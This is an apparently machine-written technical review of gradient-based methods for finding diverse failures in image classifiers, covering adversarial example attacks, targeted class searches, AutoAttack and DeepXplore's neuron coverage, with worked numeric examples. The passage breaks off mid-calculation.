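# White-box search for diverse failures in deep neural networks: methods, cost and limits

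## What counts as a diverse set of failures, and what a tester can see

A deep neural network is a program that passes an input through many layers of simple numerical units (neurons), using weights learned from data. Testers try to find the network's mistakes before it goes into use. White-box search for diverse failures is a family of testing methods that use the network's internal numbers to find many different kinds of mistakes. Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

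A classifier takes an image, which is a list of $m$ pixel values, and returns one of $k$ labels. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, $m$ is 784 and $k$ is 10. For a given image, each neuron outputs a number called its activation. Near the end of the network, each class gets a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The classifier returns the label with the highest probability. A forward pass computes all of this from the image. A backward pass works in the opposite direction and computes how a chosen quantity would change if the numbers it depends on changed slightly. Carried back to the pixels, it gives the input gradient, a list with one rate of change for each pixel.

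A misbehaviour is a wrong output for a given input, and all misbehaviours of one type form a failure category. For example, the images that a digit classifier wrongly labels "4" form one category.

### Two ways to make a classifier fail

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and altered them so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. The network misclassified the altered images, which the researchers called adversarial examples. The change is the perturbation, and the original image is the seed input. The seed's label also serves as the oracle, the standard by which a tester decides that an output is wrong. If the altered image looks the same to a person, the seed's label still applies, so nobody has to label the image again.

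For a seed $x$ and a chosen wrong label $l$, Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest perturbation $r$ that produces that label:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, and the last condition keeps every pixel within its legal range. The exact problem is hard, partly because $f$ jumps from one label to the next and so has no slope to follow. They therefore solved a smoother one:

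$$\min_r \; c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\,l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

The loss is low when the network gives label $l$ a high probability, and the constant $c$ sets how heavily the sum penalises changes to the image. An optimisation routine called L-BFGS reduces this sum, computing a new gradient at each step. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates the procedure, an outer loop then tries different values of $c$ to find the one that gives an adversarial example at minimum distance. Finding one failure therefore takes many forward and backward passes.

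The search found a failure for every sample tried, on every network studied. On two small MNIST networks, perturbations with an average size of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) raised the error rate on the training images to 100%. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, gave an error rate of 0% on the same networks. The failures lie very close to ordinary images, but in directions that random changes almost never take, which is why testers wanted gradients to find them.

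A much cheaper method followed a year later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computed the input gradient once and took a single step:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

$J$ is the loss that training minimised, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $y$ is the correct label. The loss rises as the network assigns a lower probability to $y$. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by exactly $\epsilon$, because the sign function keeps only the direction in which each pixel should move.

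Goodfellow and colleagues use a single linear unit to explain why such a crude step works. The unit's output is the product $w^\top x$ of a list of weights and the input. Adding $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ to the input raises the output by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is now the number of pixels and $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.5 and a change of 0.01 per pixel, the output moves by 3.92. Doubling the number of pixels doubles the effect, even though each pixel changes by the same amount. They claim that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, the step made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

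With L-BFGS, the tester picks the target label. The gradient sign step only moves the image away from the correct label, so the tester can't choose which label the network then assigns.

### What the nearest failure leaves out

Both methods test whether a small change can make the network fail on a given image. It nearly always can. This is useful to know once, but a tester learns little from it about the ways a particular network fails.

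In *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016) ran four searches from one handwritten 9. The fast gradient sign method made the network classify it as a 4. So did fast gradient value, a variant that follows the raw gradient and lets some pixels change more than others. Their own hot/cold method, which steers toward a chosen wrong class, also produced a 4 when aimed at the most similar class, but produced a 2 when aimed at the second most similar. The 2 required changing pixels by up to 24 grey levels out of 255, compared with 22 for the hot/cold 4. A tester who kept only the hot/cold failure with the smaller change would have missed the 2.

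Running more searches without steering them may not help much. In an appendix, Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of pure noise to an MNIST classifier and counted every confident answer as an error. The classifier answered "5" in 45.3% of those errors and never answered "8". On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, about half of the errors were "frog", and five of the classes, including "truck", never came up. Yet a single gradient step from noise toward "truck" succeeded every time, so a tester who had only sampled would have wrongly thought that this kind of network never mistakes noise for a truck. The exact proportions may not carry over to adversarial examples, because these images were noise.

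A long list of failures can also contain the same failure many times. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) collected 8,055 errors on training images and 1,215 on test images from LeNet-5, a small digit classifier. They grouped the errors by visual features and by true and predicted label, which gave 85 clusters and a few outliers. They treat each cluster as one fault. This is an approximation, because a fault in a network can't be traced to a single line as it can in ordinary code, but even a rough grouping suggests that the raw count of errors is a poor measure of what a test has found. *The Pursuit of Diversity* describes the same problem in tests of driving and walking agents. In a self-driving task, a search that rewarded both diversity and the likelihood of failure found up to 83% more unique failures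 than one that aimed only to maximise the number of failures.

### Four meanings of "diverse"

So testers want failures that differ. Papers in this field disagree, often without remarking on it, about what should differ.

Label diversity means that the wrong outputs differ, as when the model misclassifies the same 9 as a 4 in one search and as a 2 in another. A tester measures it by counting failure categories. It is the easiest kind of diversity to check because it requires only the labels.

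Perturbation diversity means that different changes lead to the same wrong label. The gradient sign step and the raw gradient both turned the 9 into a 4, but the sign step altered almost the whole image, including the background, while the raw gradient concentrated on fewer pixels. A developer who repairs the network against one of these may leave it vulnerable to the other. *Structure-Preserving Transformation* (2018) argues that the usual restriction to tiny perturbations limits this kind of diversity in adversarial examples. Rozsa and colleagues use "diversity" to cover both new labels and new perturbations.

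Activation diversity is the extent to which test inputs make different neurons respond. Its best-known measure is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a set threshold. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where a test that never runs a line of code cannot expose a bug in that line. However, earlier work by Szegedy and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that neurons are comparable to lines of code. They found that images that most excited a single neuron shared some visible trait, such as a rounded lower stroke, but images that most excited a random combination of neurons shared traits just as clearly. If single neurons have no special meaning, a test set that activates every neuron does not necessarily cover every concept in the network.

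Feature diversity is about the inputs themselves. Aghababaeyan and colleagues describe each image by the activations of a separate, publicly available network, VGG-16, and never run the network under test. Their main measure, geometric diversity, is

$$G(S) = \det\left(V_S V_S^\top\right)$$

where each row of $V_S$ holds the features of one image in the set $S$. The determinant is the squared volume that the rows span. Two nearly identical images point in nearly the same direction and span almost no volume, while very different images span a lot.

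A test set can be diverse in one of these four senses and not in another. A set of photographs may have high feature diversity and high neuron coverage but contain no failures. A network may give the label "4" to a thousand distinct perturbations. When a method is said to find more diverse failures than its rivals, the strength of that claim depends on how closely the kind of diversity it searched for matches the kind the comparison counted.

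### Levels of access

A tester can measure label diversity from the network's outputs alone, but needs access to its internals to measure activation diversity. A gradient search requires gradients, whichever kind of diversity the tester is looking for.

| The tester has | What a search can do with it |
|---|---|
| The predicted label only | Tell whether an input fails and in which category, but not how close a near miss came |
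| Class probabilities or logits | Measure partial progress toward a failure and keep the changes that help |
| Activations | Record which neurons respond, and so compute neuron coverage |
| Gradients | Learn from one backward pass how every pixel should move |
| Full weights and architecture | Compute all of the above, retrain the network, derive mathematical bounds on its behaviour |
| Training data | Compare a test input with what the network saw in training, as some coverage measures require |

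People agree more on these levels than on what to call them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as letting a tester submit inputs and analyse outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as sampling probabilities or activations, and white-box access opens the whole system, including gradients and weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines the levels in much the same way. Software testers use "white-box" more loosely, for any method that reads internals. The early searches for diverse failures are white-box in this looser sense, including those that record activations but don't use gradients.

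The meaning of "black-box" also varies. Many attacks called black-box read the class probabilities, but *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, 2019) rules out even confidence values, and *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues) also works from labels alone. The difference is large in practice, because a search that sees only labels gets no signal until the label flips. Some commercial language model interfaces return probabilities for the few most likely next words and others return none, according to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026).

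Training data has its own row because it does not come with the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically excludes it, and Casper and colleagues classify it as "outside-the-box" access, along with documentation and source code. A tester can also get gradients without the weights if the developer runs the tester's computations on its own servers and returns the results, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. The tester can then use every gradient method but cannot copy the model.

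### Three senses of "exhaustive"

Later work on black-box testing describes the white-box methods as exhaustive searches for misbehaviour. "Exhaustive" can mean covering every class, every neuron or every input, and these claims differ greatly in strength.

An exhaustive search over $k$ classes tries every wrong label, so it takes $k-1$ searches per seed. Rozsa and colleagues aimed each MNIST image at all nine wrong digits, but on ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes, they aimed only at the twenty most similar classes. Even an exhaustive search finds at most one failure per label and seed unless the tester repeats it with other perturbations, and an unsuccessful attempt does not show that the target label is unreachable.

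An exhaustive search over neurons tries to make each neuron respond at least once. It can succeed without finding any misbehaviour, and it leaves nearly all combinations of neurons untried, since even 100 neurons that are each on or off allow $2^{100}$ patterns.

The strict sense is exhaustive over a region: no input within a given distance of the seed makes the network fail. There are too many inputs to check one by one. If each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image may go up one grey level, go down one or stay the same, there are $3^{784}$ possible images, a number with 375 digits. Such a claim therefore needs a proof, and proving it requires the network's weights. Szegedy and colleagues sketched an early approach. They bounded how much each layer can magnify a change in its input, and the product of these bounds limits how much the whole network can magnify it. If the product is small enough,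 no adversarial example can exist near the seed. For AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the eight bounds they list multiply to about 793,000, before counting the network's normalisation layers. A bound this large rules out almost no adversarial examples, and it does not show that any exist.

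## Gradient search toward each wrong class

A tester without gradients can still change images at random and keep the ones that the network gets wrong. Rozsa and colleagues measured how often this works on handwritten digits. They made one million new digits with InfiMNIST, a program that applies small shifts, rotations and similar distortions to MNIST images, and ran them through three separately trained LeNet classifiers. About 2.2% of the images were adversarial.

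Rozsa and colleagues conclude that guessing of this kind can take too much computation, but 45 forward passes take very little on a network as small as LeNet. The stronger argument for gradients is that the hot/cold method lets the tester aim at one chosen wrong class at a time. Random changes leave the wrong label to chance, and a rare label may take far more than 45 tries to turn up.

### How hot/cold works

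The method starts at the logits. Write $h_j(x)$ for the logit of class $j$ on image $x$. The tester picks a wrong class $t$ to be "hot", treats the true class $y$ as "cold", and builds a vector with one entry per class:

$$\omega_j = \begin{cases} |h_j(x)| & \text{if } j = t \\ -h_j(x) & \text{if } j = y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The hot entry uses an absolute value because the logit of an unlikely class can be negative, and a negative entry would push the image away from that class. Rozsa and colleagues found that any positive hot value and any negative cold value gave a useful direction. They used the image's own logits because these already reflect the scale of each class.

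A backward pass then carries $\omega$ down to the pixels. If this pass computes exact derivatives, the result is

$$\eta = |h_t(x)|\,\nabla_x h_t(x) - h_y(x)\,\nabla_x h_y(x)$$

$\eta$ is an image-sized array of pixel changes that raise the hot logit and lower the cold one. Each target class needs its own backward pass, which requires access to gradients.

To find how far to move the image along $\eta$, the method first runs a line search, adding larger and larger multiples of $\eta$ until the label changes. It then runs a binary search, repeatedly halving the last interval to find the smallest multiple that still causes a failure. Both searches need only forward passes.

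In an invented example, an image has two pixels and three possible labels, and its true label is 9. The network is assumed to be linear, which keeps the arithmetic simple because the rates of change are the same everywhere.

| Class | Logit | Change in logit per grey level, pixel 1 | Change in logit per grey level, pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (true) | 6 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

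With 4 as the hot class, $\omega = (-6, 3, 0)$ and

$$\eta = -6\,(0.1, -0.1) + 3\,(-0.1, 0.2) = (-0.9,\ 1.2)$$

Adding $s$ times this direction changes the three logits to $6 - 0.21s$, $3 + 0.33s$ and $-1 + 0.06s$. A line search that tries $s = 1$, 3 and 7 gets the labels 9, 9 and 4, so the label changes between 3 and 7. The binary search then tries $s = 5$, 6 and 5.5, gets the labels 9, 4 and 9, and converges to 5.56. At that point pixel 1 is 5 grey levels darker and pixel 2 is 6.7 brighter. Real images have whole-number pixel values, so the second change rounds up to 7, which gives a logit of 4.9 for "4" and 4.8 for "9".

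For the same image with 2 as the hot class, $\omega = (-6, 0, 1)$ and $\eta = (-0.8, 0.5)$. The cold entry is six times as large in magnitude as the hot one, so the direction leads mostly away from 9 and only slightly toward 2. The logit for "4" overtakes the logit for "9" at $s \approx 9.7$, long before the logit for "2" could, and the search returns another 4. In the terms of the previous section, the tester gains perturbation diversity but no label diversity.

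This can happen because the method looks for the nearest mislabelled image along its direction, whatever the wrong label is. Searching toward nine targets may therefore produce fewer than nine failure categories. For the handwritten 9 in the previous section, aiming at the second most similar class did produce a 2, but Rozsa and colleagues don't report how often the label matches the target, so a tester who wants to count categories has to check the labels.

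### Fast gradient value and the PASS score

Fast gradient value, which Rozsa and colleagues also tried, is the fast gradient sign method without the sign function:

$$\eta_{\text{grad}} = \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$$

Like the sign method, it gives one direction per image, so the two methods together yield at most two failures per seed.

Comparing the results required a measure of how different an altered image looks. The usual measures are the $L_\infty$ distance, which is the largest change to any pixel, and the $L_2$ distance, which combines the changes to all pixels. Both greatly overstate the visible difference when an image shifts slightly, because pixel values change a lot along every edge even though a person sees the same digit.

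Their Perceptual Adversarial Similarity Score (PASS) has two steps. The first aligns the altered image with the original. It searches for the change of viewpoint (a homography, which covers shifts, rotations and tilts) that makes the two images correlate best. The second step computes the structural similarity index, or SSIM, an existing measure from image compression. SSIM compares a small window $p$ of one image with the matching window $q$ of the other in brightness, contrast and pattern, and multiplies the three results:

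$$\frac{k_1 + 2\,\bar p\,\bar q}{k_1 + \bar p^2 + \bar q^2}\cdot\frac{k_2 + 2\,s_p s_q}{k_2 + s_p^2 + s_q^2}\cdot\frac{k_3 + s_{pq}}{k_3 + s_p s_q}$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average brightness of window $p$, $s_p$ its standard deviation and $s_{pq}$ the covariance of the two windows. The constants $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is the PASS score, and identical images score 1.

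The four searches from the handwritten 9 show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Search | New label | PASS | $L_2$ per pixel | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 4 | 0.727 | 0.990 | 13 |
| Fast gradient value | 4 | 0.979 | 0.196 | 22 |
| Hot/cold, most similar class | 4 | 0.977 | 0.198 | 22 |
| Hot/cold, second most similar class | 2 | 0.965 | 0.239 | 24 |

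By largest pixel change, the sign method wins easily. By PASS it comes last, because it changes almost the whole picture a little.

Rozsa and colleagues count an altered image as adversarial only if its PASS score is above a threshold, which they set separately for each network and dataset. They rejected both single-gradient results for a goldfish photograph on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. The sign method produced a "starfish" with a score of 0.341, and fast gradient value produced a "loggerhead turtle" with 0.663. They accepted the two hot/cold results, a "mud turtle" at 0.986 and a "box turtle" at 0.975. When they later selected ImageNet images for training, they required a score above 0.99, higher than either hot/cold result scored. They report no ratings by human viewers and support the claim that PASS matches human perception only with the design of SSIM and example images.

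### Training on the failures

The aim was to improve the network. Rozsa and colleagues argued that the nearest failures make poor training material because they sit at the boundary between two classes. They preferred "hard positives", which are images pushed a little further in the same direction but still carrying the original label.

They trained three LeNets on the standard 60,000 MNIST images, generated altered images from each, and continued training each network three times with the images in different orders. This gave nine networks per method. They then measured error rates on the 10,000 ordinary MNIST test images and on 70,000 altered images held out of training.

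| Images added in training | Error on ordinary test images | Error on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Hot/cold, nine wrong classes, pushed 5% further | 0.673% | 14.85% |
| Hot/cold, nine wrong classes | 0.683% | 21.10% |
| Hot/cold, five wrong classes | 0.723% | 21.52% |
| Hot/cold, five wrong classes, signs only | 0.733% | 29.29% |
| Fast gradient value | 0.697% | 29.61% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.790% | 31.06% |
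| One million InfiMNIST digits (new networks) | 0.697% | 48.35% |
| None | 0.937% | 64.21% |

On ordinary digits, the best hot/cold networks and the untreated ones differ by about 26 images in 10,000. Longer training may explain some of that gap, since the untreated networks had 10,000 training iterations and the retrained ones had 20,000 more. Random transformations did almost as well on this test, and Rozsa and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is not statistically significant. However, that method used about three times as many images (one million, compared with roughly 340,000 for hot/cold).

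The differences on altered images are much larger, but the test favours networks trained on hot/cold images over those trained on gradient sign images. It contains 5,000 images of each of 14 types, and 12 of those types are versions of hot/cold. The other two are fast gradient sign and fast gradient value. The researchers also made the test images against the original networks. The results therefore show that retraining repaired many known failures, but nobody ran a fresh search against the retrained networks to see whether it would find fewer.

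The table also shows that going from five target classes to all nine wrong classes lowered the error on altered images by only 0.42 percentage points, while pushing the same images 5% further lowered it by 6.25 points. Distance from the boundary seems to have mattered more here than the four extra classes. However, two of the test's 14 types were also images pushed further, which again helps the networks that trained on such images.

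Retraining on images that have been changed too much can make a network worse at recognizing ordinary digits. In a separate experiment, Rozsa and colleagues sorted the training images by PASS score. Networks trained on images scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 had the lowest error on ordinary digits, 0.82%. Networks trained on much more distorted images, scoring between 0.25 and 0.5, had the lowest error on altered images, 5.17%, but their error on ordinary digits was 1.34%, higher than without retraining.

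For the ImageNet experiment, Rozsa and colleagues took 15 correctly classified images from each of the 1,000 classes and altered each image toward only its 20 most similar wrong classes, out of 999. This gave 300,000 altered images, of which about 250,000 passed the PASS filter. After they continued training GoogLeNet on these and the original 1.28 million images, its top-1 error (the share of images whose highest-scoring label is wrong) was 30.552%.

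The size of that improvement is hard to judge because the paper gives no starting error alongside it, and no result for a network that had the same extra training without the altered images. The paper states the gain as 0.000207 percentage points per added image, which can't be right as printed, since 250,000 images would then have cut the error by about 52 points. It calls the experiment preliminary, and the experiment doesn't test whether the network became harder to fool.

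### Aiming at classes to find any failure

Later attacks also aimed at each wrong class, but for a different purpose. Most of them build on projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and moves the image back inside an allowed region around the seed after each one. PGD usually starts from a random point in this region and may restart many times. Researchers score such an attack by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under the attack, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

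Gowal, Uesato and colleagues found a weakness in ordinary PGD (*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, 2019). A common version follows the gradient of the margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the true one, so each step targets whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit. The search can get stuck if that class's logit cannot exceed the true class's anywhere in the allowed region, even when another wrong class's logit could.

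Their MultiTargeted attack gives every wrong class its own run, with its own quantity to increase:

$$L_t(x) = h_t(x) - h_y(x)$$

MultiTargeted is hot/cold with the entries set to 1 and −1, except that it computes a new gradient at every step instead of computing one and following it in a straight line.

Gowal and colleagues tested the idea on random linear classifiers with three classes. Ordinary PGD with two restarts found a failure in 96.16% of the cases where one existed, and in 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes was reachable. MultiTargeted found one in every such case. They proved that it always will if the network is linear within the allowed region, the region is convex, and the attack makes at least one run per wrong class. Deep networks aren't linear, but those trained on adversarial examples tend to be nearly linear around their training images.

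On real networks, MultiTargeted's gains over ordinary PGD were small but consistent on colour photographs. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, MultiTargeted left 44.05% accuracy and ordinary PGD left 44.51%, with the same number of gradient computations. On ImageNet, one of two related networks looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two looked about equal under MultiTargeted. On MNIST, ordinary PGD was slightly stronger, leaving 88.21% accuracy compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. The MNIST network was far from linear around its inputs, so extra random starts helped more than extra target classes.

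Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, took a different route to the same goal. They noticed that random starting points tend to look different as lists of pixels but produce almost identical logits. Their output diversified initialisation draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class, collects the weights in a vector $w$, and moves the image in the direction

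$$\frac{\nabla_x\left(w^\top h(x)\right)}{\left\|\nabla_x\left(w^\top h(x)\right)\right\|_2}$$

After two such steps, the method switches to an ordinary attack. Each restart draws new random weights for all classes, not just for two chosen ones as in hot/cold, and the method needs no list of targets.

On a robust CIFAR-10 network, Tashiro and colleagues' method raised the average distance between the logits of two starting points from 0.38, with ordinary random starts, to 6.41. With 20 restarts and equal computation, it lowered robust accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45%. A tuned version reached 44.00% with 3,000 gradient steps per image, while MultiTargeted reached 44.03% with 180,000. So on this network the attack got most of MultiTargeted's benefit without targeting each class in turn. Tashiro and colleagues measured the diversity of the starting points, but did not count how many different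 wrong labels the attack ended on.

### The nine classes that AutoAttack tries

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, the most widely used descendant of these methods, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, two of which target particular wrong classes. One of these is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the other, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between the true class and the target. The remaining two are PGD without a target and an attack that uses only the network's outputs.

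The targeted version of PGD increases this quantity, where $h_{(1)}$ is the highest logit, $h_{(3)}$ the third highest and so on:

$$-\frac{h_y - h_t}{h_{(1)} - \left(h_{(3)} + h_{(4)}\right)/2}$$

The numerator is the same difference that MultiTargeted uses, and the denominator removes the effect of the logits' scale. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 doesn't change its decisions, but it makes the probabilities so extreme that the gradient of the usual loss can round to zero. An attack that follows that gradient then can't make progress, so a weak network looks robust.

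Both targeted attacks try the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 99 on CIFAR-100 and nine of 999 on ImageNet. Croce and Hein fixed the number at nine because the untargeted version of FAB needs a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much time and memory on ImageNet.

On datasets other than MNIST, targeted PGD beat untargeted PGD on 35 of 36 defended networks, in one case lowering robust accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%. The comparison isn't quite even, because targeted PGD had nine runs per image and untargeted PGD had five. On MNIST, untargeted PGD usually did better, as Gowal and colleagues had also found.

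The highest-scoring wrong class is not always the easiest to reach. There was already a hint of this in the goldfish photograph. On ResNet-152, another ImageNet classifier, the hot/cold search toward the 13th most similar class needed a largest pixel change of only 7 grey levels, compared with 14 for the most similar class. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, turned the point into a better way of choosing targets. They rank each wrong class by

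$$\frac{h_y(x) - h_t(x)}{\left\|\nabla_x h_y(x) - \nabla_x h_t(x)\right\|_2}$$

and attack the classes with the smallest values. The top is the gap that the target has to close, and the bottom is how fast the gap can close as the pixels change. For a linear classifier, the class with the smallest value is exactly the nearest one. In the two-pixel example above, the score is 8.3 for "4" and 23.3 for "2".

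Melamed and colleagues computed this score for the network's 100 top-ranked classes and ran attacks toward the nine with the best scores. On some ImageNet photographs, AutoAttack failed but an attack toward the network's 18th- or 52nd-ranked class succeeded. Their method also succeeded on every ImageNet photograph where AutoAttack did, in about a fifth of the time.

Still, it lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points on any network, which on ImageNet meant about three extra images in 5,000. AutoAttack's nine target classes are therefore nearly always enough to determine whether an image can fail. They are not enough to find all the ways it can fail, because AutoAttack never targets ImageNet's other 990 wrong classes and needs only one success per image.

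### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack remains the usual test. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it the most reliable evaluation to date, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust networks. Researchers often run a reduced version to save computation. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran all four attacks, but on only 1,024 images per network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test images.

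Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, propose a replacement for AutoAttack, which tests a network at a single perturbation size. They show that rankings depend on this size, and 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under the $L_2$ distance when it changed. Their method looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify each image. It draws on a pool of attacks that includes runs toward the nine highest-scoring wrong classes and runs from random starting points. A selection procedure repeatedly adds the run that moves the estimate furthest toward the best known result per forward or backward pass.

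The procedure could include or omit targeted runs, so its choices are some evidence of how useful those runs are. The table shows how many passes per image it assigned to them for each of three total budgets.

| How the attack measures a change | Budget 4,000 | Budget 8,000 | Budget 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of values changed ($L_0$) | 0 | 2,800 | 5,200 |
| Sum of all changes ($L_1$) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
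| Straight-line distance ($L_2$) | 0 | 2,200 | 4,700 |
| Largest single change ($L_\infty$) | 0 | 0 | 100 |

With a small budget, targeting particular classes was never worthwhile. Under the $L_\infty$ distance, which most of the robust networks in the study had been trained against, targeted runs received 100 of the 12,000 passes, and random restarts received most of the rest. But the procedure counted only a smaller perturbation as an improvement. It would have given no credit to a run that found a new wrong label at a slightly greater distance, so these figures provide little evidence about how to search for many failure categories.

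## Gradient search for inputs that activate unused neurons

The searches in the previous section target the classifier's output and use hidden neurons only to carry gradients back to the pixels. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) also targeted the hidden neurons, because they suspected that a network can contain faulty rules that no ordinary test image triggers. Their example is a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, in which one neuron responds to noses and another to red. If the network answers "car" when both neurons are active, a tester will only discover the fault with a picture of something like a red-nosed clown.

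Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run, doesn't measure how thoroughly tests exercise a neural network, because almost any input runs every line of the network's program. Ten random inputs gave 100% code coverage on each of the 15 networks that Pei and colleagues tested.

### Neuron coverage

They therefore proposed counting neurons instead of lines. Written as a formula, with $t$ as the activation threshold, neuron coverage is

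$$\text{NCov}(T) = \frac{\left|\{\,n \in N : \exists\, x \in T,\ \text{out}(n, x) > t\,\}\right|}{|N|}$$

$N$ is the set of all neurons, $T$ is the set of test inputs, and $\text{out}(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$. The paper's formula has "for all" ($\forall$) where this one has "there exists" ($\exists$). Read literally, the paper's version counts only neurons that every test input activates, so adding a test could never raise coverage. Pei and colleagues clearly meant "there exists", since in their experiments they count a neuron as covered once at least one input drives it above the threshold.

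If one picture activates five of a network's eight neurons, coverage is 62.5%. A second picture that activates the same five doesn't change coverage, but one that activates a sixth raises it to 75%.

Measured neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold and on how the tester scales the outputs. Where layers produced values in different ranges, Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1, so the most active neuron in a rescaled layer always scores 1, whatever the image. With a threshold of 0.75, ten random test images covered between 25.7% and 33.1% of the neurons in three digit classifiers, but at most 1.5% in three ImageNet networks. The whole MNIST test set covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in the three digit classifiers. The ordinary test set for three PDF malware detectors covered every neuron, but DeepXplore still found hundreds of failures in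 each detector.

Coverage is only useful for finding varied failures if different neurons do different things. To check this, Pei and colleagues compared pairs of digit images on LeNet-5, which has 268 neurons by their count. Each image activated about 84 of them. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, and images of different digits shared 45.9. Different classes therefore activate partly different neurons, but this doesn't show that two different mistakes on the same digit would also do so.

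### The joint objective

DeepXplore needs at least two networks trained for the same task. The seed input can be unlabelled, provided that all the networks give it the same class $c$. The search picks one network $F_j$ at random and changes the input to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

$F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ assigns to class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of a neuron that no saved test has activated yet. The first term keeps the other networks at the original class, the second lowers the chosen network's confidence in that class, and the third raises the unused neuron's output. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which balance the terms, were 1 and 0.1 for all the image and driving networks in the main experiments.

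The second term resembles the cold half of hot/cold. DeepXplore has no hot class, so the chosen network can end up at any wrong label, and label diversity is left to chance. Any extra variety has to come from the seeds and the random choices of network and neuron.

The search runs as follows:

1. Take the next seed and note the class that all the networks give it.
2. Choose one network at random to push away from that class.
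3. Choose an unused neuron and compute the gradient of the joint objective with respect to the input.
4. Alter the gradient so that the step makes only allowed changes, multiply it by a step size, and add it to the input.
5. Run every network on the new input. If the chosen network now disagrees with the others, save the input, mark the neurons it activates as covered, and return to step 1. Otherwise return to step 3.

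The program cycles through the seeds until coverage reaches the tester's target. Each visit to a seed ends at the first disagreement, so it yields at most one failure.

The third term has a weakness in the many networks that use ReLU, a function that turns every negative value into 0. A ReLU neuron with an output of 0 usually stays at 0 when the input changes slightly, so its gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. With a threshold of 0, which Pei and colleagues used for their failure counts, almost every unused ReLU neuron has a zero gradient. A higher threshold makes a useful gradient more likely, because a neuron can then be partly active and still count as unused.

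In an invented example of one step, two networks, A and B, tell 9s from 4s, and each answers "4" when its confidence in "9" falls below 0.5. The image has two pixels, with values of 0.5 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and both networks call it a 9. DeepXplore has picked B as the network whose answer it will try to change. The unused neuron is also in B and counts as activated when its output exceeds 0.25. The rates of change are again the same for all pixel values.

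| Quantity | Value at the seed | Change per unit, pixel 1 | Change per unit, pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's confidence in "9" | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B's confidence in "9" | 0.62 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Output of the unused neuron | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

With $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$, the gradient is

$$(0.1,\ 0.2) - (0.4,\ -0.2) + (0.2,\ 0.3) = (-0.1,\ 0.7)$$

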